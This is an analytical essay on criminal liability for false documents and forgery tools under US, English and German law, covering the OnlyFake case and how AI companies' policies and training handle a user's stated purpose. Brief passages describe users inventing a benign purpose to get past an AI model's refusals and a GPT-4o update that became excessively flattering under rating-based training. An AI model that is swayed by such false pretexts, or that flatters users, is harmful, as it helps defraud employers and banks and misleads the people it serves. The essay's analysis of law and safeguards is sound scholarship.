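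Prop makers' best argument rests on the word "appears". A card with the wrong layout, or with "PROP" across the holder's face, may not look as if any government issued it. Inventing the agency is a less reliable precaution. In 2006, Leonard Fuller stopped at a border post in Idaho on his way to Canada, said he was an off-duty law enforcement officer, and asked the customs officers to store his gun. He showed them a badge and a card that named him as a commander in the "United States Special Response Department Anti-Terrorism Unit". A jury convicted him of possessing a false identity document, even though no such department existed.

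In *United States v. Fuller*, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction (Tashima, 2008). Judge Tashima reasoned that a card can appear to come from the United States even if the agency on it is imaginary, and gave the example of a badge for a judge of the "Twelfth Circuit", a court that does not exist. The judge conceded that Fuller's card was suspect on its face, but left the jury to decide how it appeared. Fuller was charged with possession under section 1028(a)(6), not production, but the definition that governs production uses much the same words. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Types Of Identification Documents* also counts cards from non-existent government bodies as false documents. Neither source settles whether the law covers a card from an imaginary state, which is one way for a model to deal with request A. A jury might well find that a licence from a state nobody has heard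 of does not appear to come from any government.

Section 1028 covers only government documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Governmental Issuers* confirms that it does not cover bank cards, club memberships, or identity cards from private schools or private employers. The section also does not cover the restaurant receipt, the eighteenth-century letter or the job reference.

### The label that Congress gave up on

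Congress once regulated the form of privately made identity cards. Section 1738, passed in 1982, required businesses that supplied cards showing a person's age or date of birth to print "NOT A GOVERNMENT DOCUMENT" diagonally on the front and back of each card. The words had to be clear, indelible and in capitals of at least 12-point type. Sending out a card without the label was a misdemeanour.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Phony Identification and Credentials via the Internet* (2002) describes how online sellers responded to this rule. Robert Sek, who ran a site called theidshop.com, mailed his cards in sealed plastic pouches with the required words printed on the pouch. The card slid out easily, and its own disclaimer was in roughly 2-point type where a real licence has its small print. The Subcommittee's staff ordered an Oklahoma licence from Sek in a fictitious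 name and received a close copy of a real one. Police estimated that the site took about 21,000 orders, worth $1 million, between the end of November 1999 and February 2000.

Sek's cards did not comply with section 1738 because the label was not indelibly marked on them, but sellers could still cite the rule in their defense. The Subcommittee found that no prosecutor had ever brought a case specifically under section 1738. Thomas Seitz, who used false documents from the internet to commit fraud, testified that the "novelty use only" notices on such sites had not deterred him at all.

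Congress repealed the rule in December 2000. Representative McCollum told the House that the bill would close a loophole that had let manufacturers escape liability (*Internet False Identification Prevention Act of 2000*, Congressional Record, 2000). A maker can no longer claim that a label makes a realistic card lawful. But someone who only possesses one false state licence does not break section 1028 unless they intend it for some further wrong, so the Subcommittee's report overstated the effect when it claimed that it was now a felony to produce, possess or sell any document resembling a government identity document.

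Appearance still matters after the repeal. The Subcommittee left out sites that sold obvious jokes, such as a "Backseat Driver's License", because nobody could commit bank fraud with one. Such cards are safe because they look nothing like real IDs, and peeling something off wouldn't change that. A "specimen" mark on an AI-generated licence is closer to Sek's pouch if the person who receives the image can edit it out.

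### Authority, excuse and consent in England

English law also has offences that don't require the double intention, but some of them make more allowance for a good reason. Section 5(2) of the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 makes it an offence to have certain false documents, knowing or believing them to be false, "without lawful authority or excuse". The list includes cheques, share certificates, bank cards, postage stamps, and certified copies of birth and marriage records. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 5(1) covers the same documents and carries up to ten years, but the prosecution has to prove the double intention. So under these subsections a bad purpose makes the offence more serious, but a person without one can still be guilty.

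A designer who makes a realistic false cheque for a film does not commit forgery, but may commit an offence by keeping it unless the film counts as an excuse, a term the Act does not define. Ormerod and Laird's *Forgery* accepts that a private citizen, and not only a police officer, may hold a false document in order to hand it in. It predicts that courts will not be generous beyond that and are unlikely to excuse someone who keeps a forgery as a curiosity. However, once there is some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must satisfy the jury that the excuse doesn't hold.

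An 1896 case about stamps, *Dickins v Gill*, suggests how narrow an "excuse" can be. The owner of a newspaper for stamp collectors had made a die, a printing tool, so that the paper could show a postage stamp in black and white. The court held that the owner had no lawful authority or excuse for possessing it under an 1884 Post Office statute with similar wording. Ormerod and Laird read the case as suggesting that the lack of any intent to defraud is not in itself an excuse. In the United States, Congress began to make exceptions for pictures of stamps in 1923, after a senator explained that the country had a great many collectors and that the pictures were usually for children.

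False driving licences and passports now come under the Identity Documents Act 2010. Section 4 requires an "improper intention", but a less demanding one than forgery does. The person need only intend to use the document to establish personal information about themselves, whether or not anyone would suffer prejudice. Section 6 covers possession without that intention, unless the person has a "reasonable excuse". A film-maker with a false British licence could at least argue to a jury that the film was a reasonable excuse, but an American film-maker could not make that argument under section 1028(a)(1).

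Section 18 of the 1981 Act makes it a separate offence to reproduce all or part of a British banknote without prior written consent from the authority that issues it. The offence applies at any scale, whereas in America a small picture is safer than a full-size one. A good purpose can help the copier only by persuading the issuer to consent.

### Why legislators leave intent out

One reason is that people other than its maker can do harm with a false banknote or licence. If an actor lends a prop licence to a younger brother, it will work as well at the door of a bar as one made by a criminal. A false document can also be used to get a genuine one. Seitz used a false birth certificate to get a genuine state identity card, which is much harder to detect than a fake. Even a poor copy can work. The Subcommittee describes how government investigators used false police credentials that bore little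 resemblance to real ones to get past security at 21 highly protected sites, including the CIA and FBI. A Florida officer told the Subcommittee that more than 200 kinds of state licence and identity card were in valid use, too many for most police officers to recognise.

Intent is also easy to deny. The sellers in the Subcommittee's investigation said their products were for novelty, entertainment or education. One of them, Tim Beachum, also promised customers identity cards "so real that you could fool your own mother". That advertisement would have helped a prosecutor, but a more careful seller would not have written it. A Treasury official gave a similar reason for keeping the colour rule for banknotes, warning that colour negatives came with a "ready-made alibi". If the offence is making the item without authority, claiming an innocent purpose is no defence.

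Both arguments depend on there being few honest uses, because otherwise the rule would catch mostly innocent people. Stevens thought the Congress that first banned pictures of money presumed that anyone making them had bad intentions, and that this was reasonable at the time. That presumption became less reasonable as such pictures came to be used in magazines and textbooks, and Congress responded with the 1958 exemption. The same Florida officer knew of no lawful use for a "novelty" identity card. That may be true of the cards that officer seized, but others are used as film props or to train shop and bar staff to spot fakes.

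Justice Brennan argued against such rules in *Regan*. Section 474 made people criminally liable even if they had no unlawful intent and nobody could use the picture to cheat. Other laws already punished people who made or passed imitation money in order to defraud. As Brennan read what remained of the exemption, a protester who painted part of a banknote orange on a placard would commit a crime, while a publisher could lawfully make an enlarged negative capable of printing the front of a dollar bill. A counterfeiter would copy a real note, not a magazine cover. The rules burdened people who obeyed them, such as the editors at Time who withdrew covers after Secret Service warnings and used pictures they thought less effective.

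White answered that a court should not judge the colour rule by its effect on one careful publisher. If Time were exempt, everyone else who wanted to print colour pictures of money would have to be exempt too, and nobody could be sure that they would all be as careful. This is a fair defence of a rule that bans some harmless copies because officials cannot easily tell them from dangerous ones. It does not justify punishing the protester, since anyone can see that an orange banknote on a placard is not money.

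A full-size, realistic driving licence is a harder case. The maker may be entirely innocent, but the card looks real enough to be dangerous in someone else's hands. That is a good reason to control who makes such cards, but a weaker reason to treat an honest maker as a serious criminal. English law at least reserves its heavier sentences for people with a bad intention. Under section 1028(a)(1), a props department and a person who sells licences to teenagers may have committed the same offence, so how differently the law treats them depends largely on whom prosecutors charge and what sentence a judge imposes.

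## When is it a crime to make or supply the means of forgery?

An AI company's system may draw a false driving licence if a user asks, but the company doesn't usually intend to make one, so it has more in common with a seller of printing equipment than with a forger. Criminal law has rules for people who make, keep or sell such equipment, and most of these rules depend on how specialised the equipment is. A person who has a tool that is good for little except forgery, and knows what it is, may already be guilty, but if the tool has many ordinary uses, prosecutors must prove that the person meant it to be used for a crime.

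### Engraved plates and ordinary pens

Under section 170.40 of New York's Penal Law, a person commits criminal possession of forgery devices by making or possessing a plate, die or other article "specifically designed" for forging written instruments, if they know what it is. Making or possessing something merely capable of such use is also an offence, but only if the person intends to forge with it or to help or allow someone else to. The maximum is seven years in prison either way. Someone who keeps an engraved plate for printing false car titles can therefore be guilty without planning to use it, while someone who owns a colour printer is guilty only if they intend it to be used for forgery.

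The tool's design is accepted in place of proof of intent. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to own a plate for printing false titles, so the rule will rarely catch an innocent person. If the same rule applied to owning a printer, almost everyone it caught would be innocent.

In England, section 5 of the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 sets the same two grades of offence, with the same maximum sentences, for equipment as for the false cheques and other documents it lists. Section 5(3) covers having a machine, paper or other material, knowing it is specially designed or adapted for making one of those documents. Prosecutors must also prove that the person intended someone to make a false one and use it with the double intention. Section 5(4) doesn't require proof of that intention, but a person with lawful authority or excuse commits no offence under it.

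The word "specially" excludes ordinary items. *Forgery* explains that a pen does not qualify, even if its owner intends to forge a cheque with it, and neither does a household cleanser that can strip the signature off a credit card. But the equipment need not be designed for *false* documents. A stolen chequebook qualifies because its paper is specially designed for making cheques. On that reading, a company that prints cheques for banks also has equipment covered by section 5(4), but it acts lawfully because the banks have authorised the work.

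Section 5 of the Identity Documents Act 2010 has the same structure. It covers apparatus or material that a person knows to be specially designed or adapted for making false identity documents. The person must intend that someone will make such a document and that someone will use it to establish or check personal information. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The lesser offence in section 6, which applies only when the person has no "reasonable excuse", also covers this equipment.

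American federal law combines the two conditions. The Ninth Circuit's *15.5 Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, a model jury instruction for section 1028(a)(5) of Title 18, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly produced, transferred or possessed a "document-making implement" and intended it to be used in making a false identification document. The statute defines such implements as those specifically configured or primarily used for making identity documents, and includes templates, computer files and software. Under the words "primarily used", an ordinary scanner can qualify if its owner mostly uses it to make such documents.

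Section 1028(a)(5) requires only that the defendant intend somebody to make a false identity document, not that the defendant intend anybody to cheat with it. A props designer who builds a realistic licence template for a film seems to have the required intent, and may also break section 1028(a)(1) by producing the card.

A recent case from Buffalo shows that a forger can use ordinary equipment that a school office might own. *California man pleads guilty to making fake id's for delivery drivers* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of New York, 2026) lists what border officers found in Miguel Angel Guevara-Murillo's car: a laptop, a card printer, blank plastic cards, a scanner and a paper cutter. Guevara-Murillo had used them to make counterfeit state identity documents, which he sold for $250 to people who wanted to work for a food delivery company. He pleaded guilty to possessing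 "device-making equipment", which carries up to 15 years in prison.

### Software, templates and saved prompts

The closed list in the 1981 Act leaves out receipts, references and most other everyday documents, as well as the tools for making them. The Fraud Act 2006 fills much of this gap. Section 6 makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to have any article for use in fraud, and section 8 says that an article can be a program or data in electronic form. The courts require that the person who has the article intends someone to use it for fraud, though not for any particular fraud. A pen therefore counts if its owner intends to alter a cheque with it. A text file of prompts that reliably produce restaurant receipts presumably counts too, if its owner is saving them for false expense claims. A teacher could lawfully keep the same file for the budgeting class in request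 B.

Section 7 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article, either knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. This is close to New York's distinction, applied to trade. A seller who only knows that some customers will misuse a general-purpose product has neither state of mind.

German law covers fewer kinds of document but is more explicit about software. Section 149 of the Criminal Code punishes people who prepare to counterfeit money or official stamps by making, obtaining, storing or passing on certain equipment. This includes plates, negatives, computer programs and similar devices that are by their nature suited to the crime, which seems to exclude an ordinary office copier, although anyone can try to copy a banknote on one. The maximum prison sentence is five years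 for money and two years for stamps. Section 275 has a similar rule for official identity papers, but neither section covers receipts or private letters. Someone who voluntarily gives up the plan can escape punishment if they also remove any danger that others will carry it out, and destroy the tools or hand them to the authorities.

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, does not oblige states to ban software for forging documents. Article 7 requires them to criminalise entering or altering computer data so that it becomes inauthentic, with the intent that people treat it as authentic for legal purposes. States may also require intent to defraud. Article 6 covers making or supplying programs and other devices "designed or adapted primarily" for crime, with the intent that they be used for it. However, the crimes in question are only those in articles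 2 to 5, essentially hacking, interception and sabotage, so article 6 does not cover tools for forgery.

The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Convention's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought this would make the offence almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every tool a criminal might use, because that would have included a lot of legitimate software.

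### A site that sold nothing else

OnlyFake was about as specialised as a document service can be. Its Ukrainian founder, Yurii Nazarenko, told his story to the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. Nazarenko began by editing scans of passports by hand, and a good fake could take a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled them in with a customer's details. He added generative AI only after that, when OnlyFake was already a forgery tool.

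*Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) lists the fake documents customers could order: driving licences for all fifty states, American passports and passport cards, Social Security cards, and passports from about 56 other countries. Customers received images rather than physical cards, and could choose whether an image looked like a scan or a photograph of a document lying on a table. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept such images when they check who is opening an account. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and could buy packages of up to 1,000 documents, with discounts for bulk orders.

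The documents worked at least some of the time. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where 'Neural Networks' Churn Out Fake IDs* reported in early 2024 on a test in which the site produced an image of a convincing California licence that appeared to be lying on a fluffy carpet. The reporters used another OnlyFake document to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The site charged $15 and claimed it could generate up to 20,000 documents a day. Prosecutors put the total at roughly 10,000 or more from about 2021 to 2024, so the advertised daily capacity was probably exaggerated, or at least far more than customers bought.

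Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a post on a blog about financial crime, reports that the site carried a disclaimer allowing customers to use the products only "as a joke for friends". According to the post, the indictment alleges that, despite the disclaimer, Nazarenko knew people were buying his fakes in bulk on forums where criminals commonly did business, and it describes a customer service representative giving an undercover FBI agent tips on getting the fakes past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Agents bought five documents in May and June 2024.

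That answer treats the disclaimer as weak evidence about intent. A person who wants to amuse friends has little need for a thousand passports, and no need for advice on an exchange's checks. Nazarenko's behaviour also weakened the disclaimer. He deleted emails after the 2024 exposé, according to SC Media, and had routed payments through several wallets. But no jury assessed the disclaimer, because Nazarenko pleaded guilty on 26 February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. He agreed to forfeit $1.2 million.

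The offence carried up to 15 years in prison, but Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that the judge considered the year Nazarenko had already spent behind bars sufficient punishment. Immigration authorities then detained him, and by November 2026 he was free and living in Asia.

The prosecutors described the charges as among the first for digital fake identification documents. They evidently believed that a picture on a screen can count as an identification document, though the wording of section 1028 leaves this somewhat uncertain. A guilty plea doesn't set a precedent, so another defendant could still contest the point.

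### Does knowledge make a seller guilty?

Most suppliers are more like the shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives than like Nazarenko. American courts developed much of their approach to such suppliers in conspiracy cases involving suppliers of sugar, morphine and telephone message services.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy merely because they knew what the goods were for. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold morphine by mail to a small-town doctor in South Carolina. The doctor bought thousands of tablets a month, while an average doctor needed a few hundred a year. The company offered bulk discounts and kept selling after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it about such sales.

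Morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted drug, so a seller had more reason to notice an odd order. The Court relied on the whole course of dealing, in which the company had encouraged orders that made sense only as illegal trade. It did not say that one suspicious sale of morphine would make the seller a conspirator.

*People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal court decision, is the best-known attempt to turn this into a test. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it for business. The court held that he had not joined a conspiracy to commit prostitution. Knowledge of a customer's crime was not enough without an intent to further it. A court could infer that intent if the supplier had a stake in the crime, for example by charging criminals inflated prices, or if the product had no legitimate use. It could also infer intent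 if the volume of sales was grossly out of proportion to any legitimate demand, or if sales to criminals made up a large share of the supplier's business. None of this was true of Lauria, who charged the usual rates for an ordinary service.

The *Lauria* court suggested an exception for serious crimes, where a supplier's knowledge alone might be enough for liability. One of its examples was an answering service that knowingly carried messages for people passing counterfeit money. The customer's crime in *Lauria* was only a misdemeanour, but forging a government document is usually a felony, so a supplier who knows about a specific plan to do it cannot safely rely on the case.

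Some legislatures have gone further than the conspiracy cases. In New York, a person is guilty of criminal facilitation if they believe they are probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and they provide means that do help that person commit a felony. In England, section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 covers an act capable of assisting an offence, if the person believes that the offence will happen and that the act will assist it. The Act gives a defence to people who acted reasonably. Under either law, a supplier can be guilty without wanting the crime to happen, but a general awareness that some customers are criminals is unlikely to be enough.

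### What *Cox v. Sony* adds

In March 2026 the Supreme Court considered the case of Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of lawful users and some persistent wrongdoers. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about music piracy on its customers' connections. Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that over two years Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

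The Court ruled unanimously for the provider. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, seven justices joined the main opinion and two agreed only with the result. The majority held that a service provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that this intent can be shown in only two ways. Either the provider induced the infringement, for instance by promoting the service as a way to infringe, or it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some users will infringe is not enough. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling upended decades of lower-court decisions that had accepted knowledge as a basis for liability.

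Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority's rule was too rigid. They would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis for liability, and noted that a court can sometimes infer intent when a person acts knowing that harm is substantially certain to follow. But they still found too little evidence that the provider meant to help anyone infringe.

*Cox v. Sony* is a civil copyright case, so it does not bind courts in forgery cases, where a statute such as section 1028(a)(5) or New York's facilitation offence sets the mental element. But its reasoning resembles that of the criminal law. "Tailored" means much the same as "specially designed", and the Court relied on an earlier opinion that compared copyright with the sale of alcohol to a buyer who might misuse it.

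Ochoa objects that the majority overlooked a difference between products and services. A company that sells a video recorder loses contact with it after the sale, but a company that runs a service deals with the same customer repeatedly and may learn what that customer is doing while it can still stop providing the service. This objection applies more strongly to an AI company than to an internet provider, because the AI company's system reads each request and generates the image.

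### Where image models fall

A general-purpose image model is not specially designed for forgery. People use it for birthday cards, advertisements and diagrams, and it is no more specific to driving licences than a pen is to cheques. Its maker would therefore normally be guilty only if they intended the forgery or, under the stricter statutes, at least knew of a particular one.

Refusals and filters help the company here, because they are evidence that it doesn't want the forgeries. In *Cox v. Sony* the majority pointed to the provider's warnings and suspensions, even though the provider terminated few accounts. A lack of refusals and filters would not by itself prove that a company wants the forgeries. In *Grokster* (2005), an earlier case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court counted the lack of filters against the companies only alongside other evidence, such as their efforts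 to attract users of a notorious piracy service. So the general law on suppliers probably gives an AI company a reason to refuse some requests without requiring it to.

The more specific the company's knowledge, the worse its legal position. Suppose one account orders 400 licences in different names within a week, and an employee reviews the account, realises what is happening and leaves it open because the customer pays well. That is closer to the morphine sales than to Lauria's answering service. It is less clear what the company knows if only its software has read the requests. The company may also be at risk if it chooses not to look, given how the law treats people who deliberately avoid finding out.

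Products built on a general model can range from general-purpose tools, like a pen, to forgery services, like OnlyFake. A receipt generator has honest customers, such as a small café without a proper till, and its marketing may decide whether supplying it is a crime. A promise that the receipts will get past an employer's expense software would help a prosecutor as much as Tim Beachum's boast about "novelty" identity cards. Somebody who takes a freely downloadable image model and trains it further on pictures of real licences may have made a "specifically configured" tool under the federal definition, even though the company that released the original model had not.

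A hosted model also differs from a printing press because it makes the document itself. A prosecutor could argue that the company running it produced the false licence, as OnlyFake did, rather than just supplying a tool. But the prosecutor would struggle to prove knowledge, because no one at the company normally knows that the particular licence exists.

### Do these offences punish people too early?

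Someone who owns a plate for false titles has not yet deceived anyone and may never do so. Critics of preparatory offences say the state should wait, because people often change their minds and because objects and files are poor evidence of what someone was going to do. English law usually does not punish people this early. *Forgery* notes that in *Bowles* (2004) a court held that drafting a will for a vulnerable neighbour and keeping it in a drawer was not even an attempt to make a false instrument. The legal philosopher Andrew von Hirsch also objected that when a harm depends on another person's later choice, it seems unfair to blame the first person unless they were somehow involved in that choice.

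Defenders of the offences can reply that if police find a stack of blank cards and wait, they may not get another chance to intervene before the forger sells the finished documents. Germany's rule on voluntary abandonment also answers part of the objection, because it gives people who have prepared a crime a strong reason to stop.

The objection is much weaker against suppliers than against people preparing their own forgeries. The person with the will in the drawer still had to take it out and use it. Nazarenko had nothing left to do once a customer had downloaded a passport, and he could not have called it back if he had changed his mind. He had also chosen to be involved by building a service for people who needed false papers and taking their money. Section 5(4) of the 1981 Act is harder to defend. Under it, a collector who keeps an old cheque-printing plate as a curiosity could go to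 prison for up to two years without having meant to forge anything or help anyone who did.

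## What do AI companies' rules say about a user's stated purpose?

The law leaves AI companies fairly free to decide which documents their models will make. Their usage policies set out what customers may do with a product, while documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec set out how the model should respond. Customers know their own purposes, but the model usually has to infer them, so a rule that works for customers may not work for the model. For example, a person about to cheat their employer with a fake receipt can easily tell that a ban on fraud applies to them, but a model that receives request B has to guess whether the ban applies.

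### Rules for customers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, restricts false documents almost entirely by purpose. Customers may not use OpenAI's services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", or for illicit activities. No clause names receipts, certificates or identity cards. A props department that orders a driving licence for a film deceives nobody, so it seems to comply with the fraud clause. In the United States, it might still break the clause on illicit activities, because section 1028(a)(1) can make producing the card a crime whatever its purpose.

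This wording allows for the view, expressed by an OpenAI spokesperson in 2025, that a fake receipt can have an honest use such as teaching financial literacy. OpenAI has since tightened other parts of the policy, but it still prohibits fraud without prohibiting fake receipts themselves.

OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* comes closer to the legal idea of authority. It covers ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and prohibits impersonating people or organisations "without consent or legal right". In request D, this rule would distinguish the manager, who has the employer's consent to write on its letterhead, from the applicant, who doesn't.

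Lying about a purpose may itself break OpenAI's rules. The usage policies prohibit "circumventing our safeguards", which could well cover someone who invents a budgeting class to get past a refusal, even if they never use the receipt. They also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so a reporter who requests fake passports to test the filters may be in breach, even though many people would approve of the purpose.

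Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to "create, buy, or sell falsified documents", and its examples are fake IDs, licences, currency, government documents, and financial or employment records. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies. The list is broader than section 1028, since it arguably covers receipts as financial records and job references as employment records.

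Anthropic's rule is less clear about whether purpose matters. The clause appears under a heading about fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, which suggests that "falsified" means made to deceive. On that reading, the film prop is allowed. But the word could also just mean "not genuine", which would forbid the prop. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says that its ban on impersonation doesn't cover "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The clause on documents has no such exception, perhaps because Anthropic didn't want one, or perhaps because it thought a prop not meant to deceive wasn't falsified and so didn't need one.

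Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI is closer to OpenAI's. It bans fraud, scams and other deceptive actions, and impersonation intended to deceive. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. These exceptions are much like the purpose condition in *Regan*, though the First Amendment doesn't bind Google.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer never sees their requests. The licence for the original Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, also has a rule about purpose, which forbids users to generate verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others". This rule works like a term in a contract, and the developer can enforce it only if it later finds out what the user did.

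OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes take a good purpose into account after checking it. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to its usage policies after reviewing who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. Anthropic lets people apply for adjusted safeguards in certain fields, and names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither company mentions film props or teaching materials. A studio could ask OpenAI for an exception, much as it could ask the Bank of England for consent to reproduce a banknote, but few teachers would request an exception for a single receipt.

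### Rules for the model

Under the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, a stated purpose could change the model's answer. In an example from *Introducing the Model Spec*, the model declines to give a user tips on getting away with shoplifting, but lists some shoplifting methods when the user says they own a small shop and asks what to look out for. The user could be lying, and a thief could learn from the list, but OpenAI said it regarded this as misuse by a human, not misbehaviour by the AI.

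In the much longer October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to refuse if a user asks them to facilitate illicit behaviour, including by giving instructions or improving the user's own plan. This is a "root" rule, the highest level, so neither a user nor a company building a product on the model can switch it off. But the model still has to decide whether making a receipt for a budgeting class facilitates anything illicit, and the stated purpose is some of the evidence it has.

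Other rules in the same document give a stated purpose less weight. OpenAI says there is no "good cause" exception for what it calls restricted and sensitive content, and that the model should not supply new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. These rules cover matters such as dangerous information and private data, and OpenAI doesn't list forged documents among them. The Spec does, however, allow some sensitive content in scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts.

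OpenAI uses one example to explain why it distrusts what users say about themselves. A user who claims to be a parent of two young daughters and plans to vote for Candidate X asks the model to change their mind. OpenAI wants the model to give general arguments and relevant information, but not persuasion tailored to this person. Otherwise, anyone could get round the rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The same reasoning would apply to request A. If saying "it's a film prop" were enough to get a realistic licence, people who wanted one to use at a bar would soon learn to say it too.

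In another example, a user asks for the mayor's personal phone number. The model declines, but offers to help the user reach the mayor's office if they explain why they want to get in touch. The user's purpose affects what other help the model gives, but the model won't provide the number for any purpose.

Stating a bad purpose affects the response more than stating a good one. A user who says they like to taunt a child at school for being gay, and asks for new taunts, doesn't get any. Users have every reason to hide such a purpose, so admitting to it is fairly strong evidence. Claiming a good purpose is weaker evidence because anyone can easily do it.

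OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, reports that the new version is organised around five values, the first being "faithfulness to human intent". The phrase seems to refer mainly to understanding what a person wants the model to do, which is different from the intent that forgery law requires. A request for a receipt for two coffees can be perfectly clear without showing whether the user means to cheat anyone with it.

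OpenAI also says it doesn't simply tell its models to follow whichever instructions are good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave. When Claude can't check a user's claims, Anthropic suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send that message in that context, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to help with even if most senders mean badly, because the potential harm is small or the benefits are large. A user's stated reasons can make Claude more or less willing to help, and clear ill intent can be a reason to refuse something it would otherwise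 do.

A criminal court tries to find out what one defendant intended, whereas Claude, following this advice, would consider the range of people who might send request B and choose one answer for all of them. They could include teachers, designers, pranksters and people who might file false expense claims. The words "for a budgeting class" matter because they change who is likely to be sending the request.

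Under Anthropic's guidance, a user who gives false context to get help also takes on at least part of the responsibility for any harm, and Claude has behaved reasonably if it did its best with a sensible reading of what it knew. Most people would judge a human assistant the same way. But an employer who pays a false claim loses the same amount whoever is responsible, so the model's honest mistake can be excusable even if the document wasn't safe to make.

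### How a written rule reaches an answer

A company can enforce its rules by training the model to follow them, filtering requests and finished outputs, and banning customers afterwards. A filter on finished pictures may never receive the user's stated purpose, so it may block pictures of certain objects regardless of whether the user intends to deceive anyone, even if the written policy is about deception.

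Anthropic tells customers that its real-time safeguards may block or limit some outputs, and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy, so an honest user can follow every rule and still get a refusal. OpenAI likewise says that it may add system-level precautions outside the Model Spec, such as blocking specific requests or monitoring for unusual activity.

Training can also fail to make a model follow its developer's rules. In 2025, OpenAI described the Spec as intended behaviour that its production models did not yet fully show. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, gives an example of the gap. OpenAI's Spec discouraged flattery, but in April 2025 the company released a GPT-4o update trained partly on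 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became excessively flattering. Training could weaken a model's compliance with a rule against helping with fraud in the same way if users reliably gave a thumbs-up to realistic receipts.

Account bans come last, when the companies have better evidence. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scam scripts, impersonation and translation. Months of translated messages from one network can show its purpose, even if a single message might look harmless. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total covers bans for breaching any of the company's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so we can infer little about forgery from it.

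### Training on the answer instead of the apparent intent

Since 2025 OpenAI has tried to make its models rely less on guesses about intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model helps as far as possible while leaving out what would enable harm. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the Model Spec's refusal style to match (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

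Earlier models learned to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, show how fragile this sorting was with two requests about igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from a distance. Both ask for the same details, including the minimum current and the length of the leads. One reads like an engineering exercise, and OpenAI's o3 model answered it in full. The other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused. Neither user said what the information was for, and the model inferred a purpose from the phrasing.

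In the new training, the researchers first give a model a request together with the safety policy for the request's category, and have it reason about the policy before answering. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers, but leave the policy out of the request so that the model learns to recall it. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives.

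In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives a reward for each. One grader gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, where 0 is a severe or definite violation of the policy. Another gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

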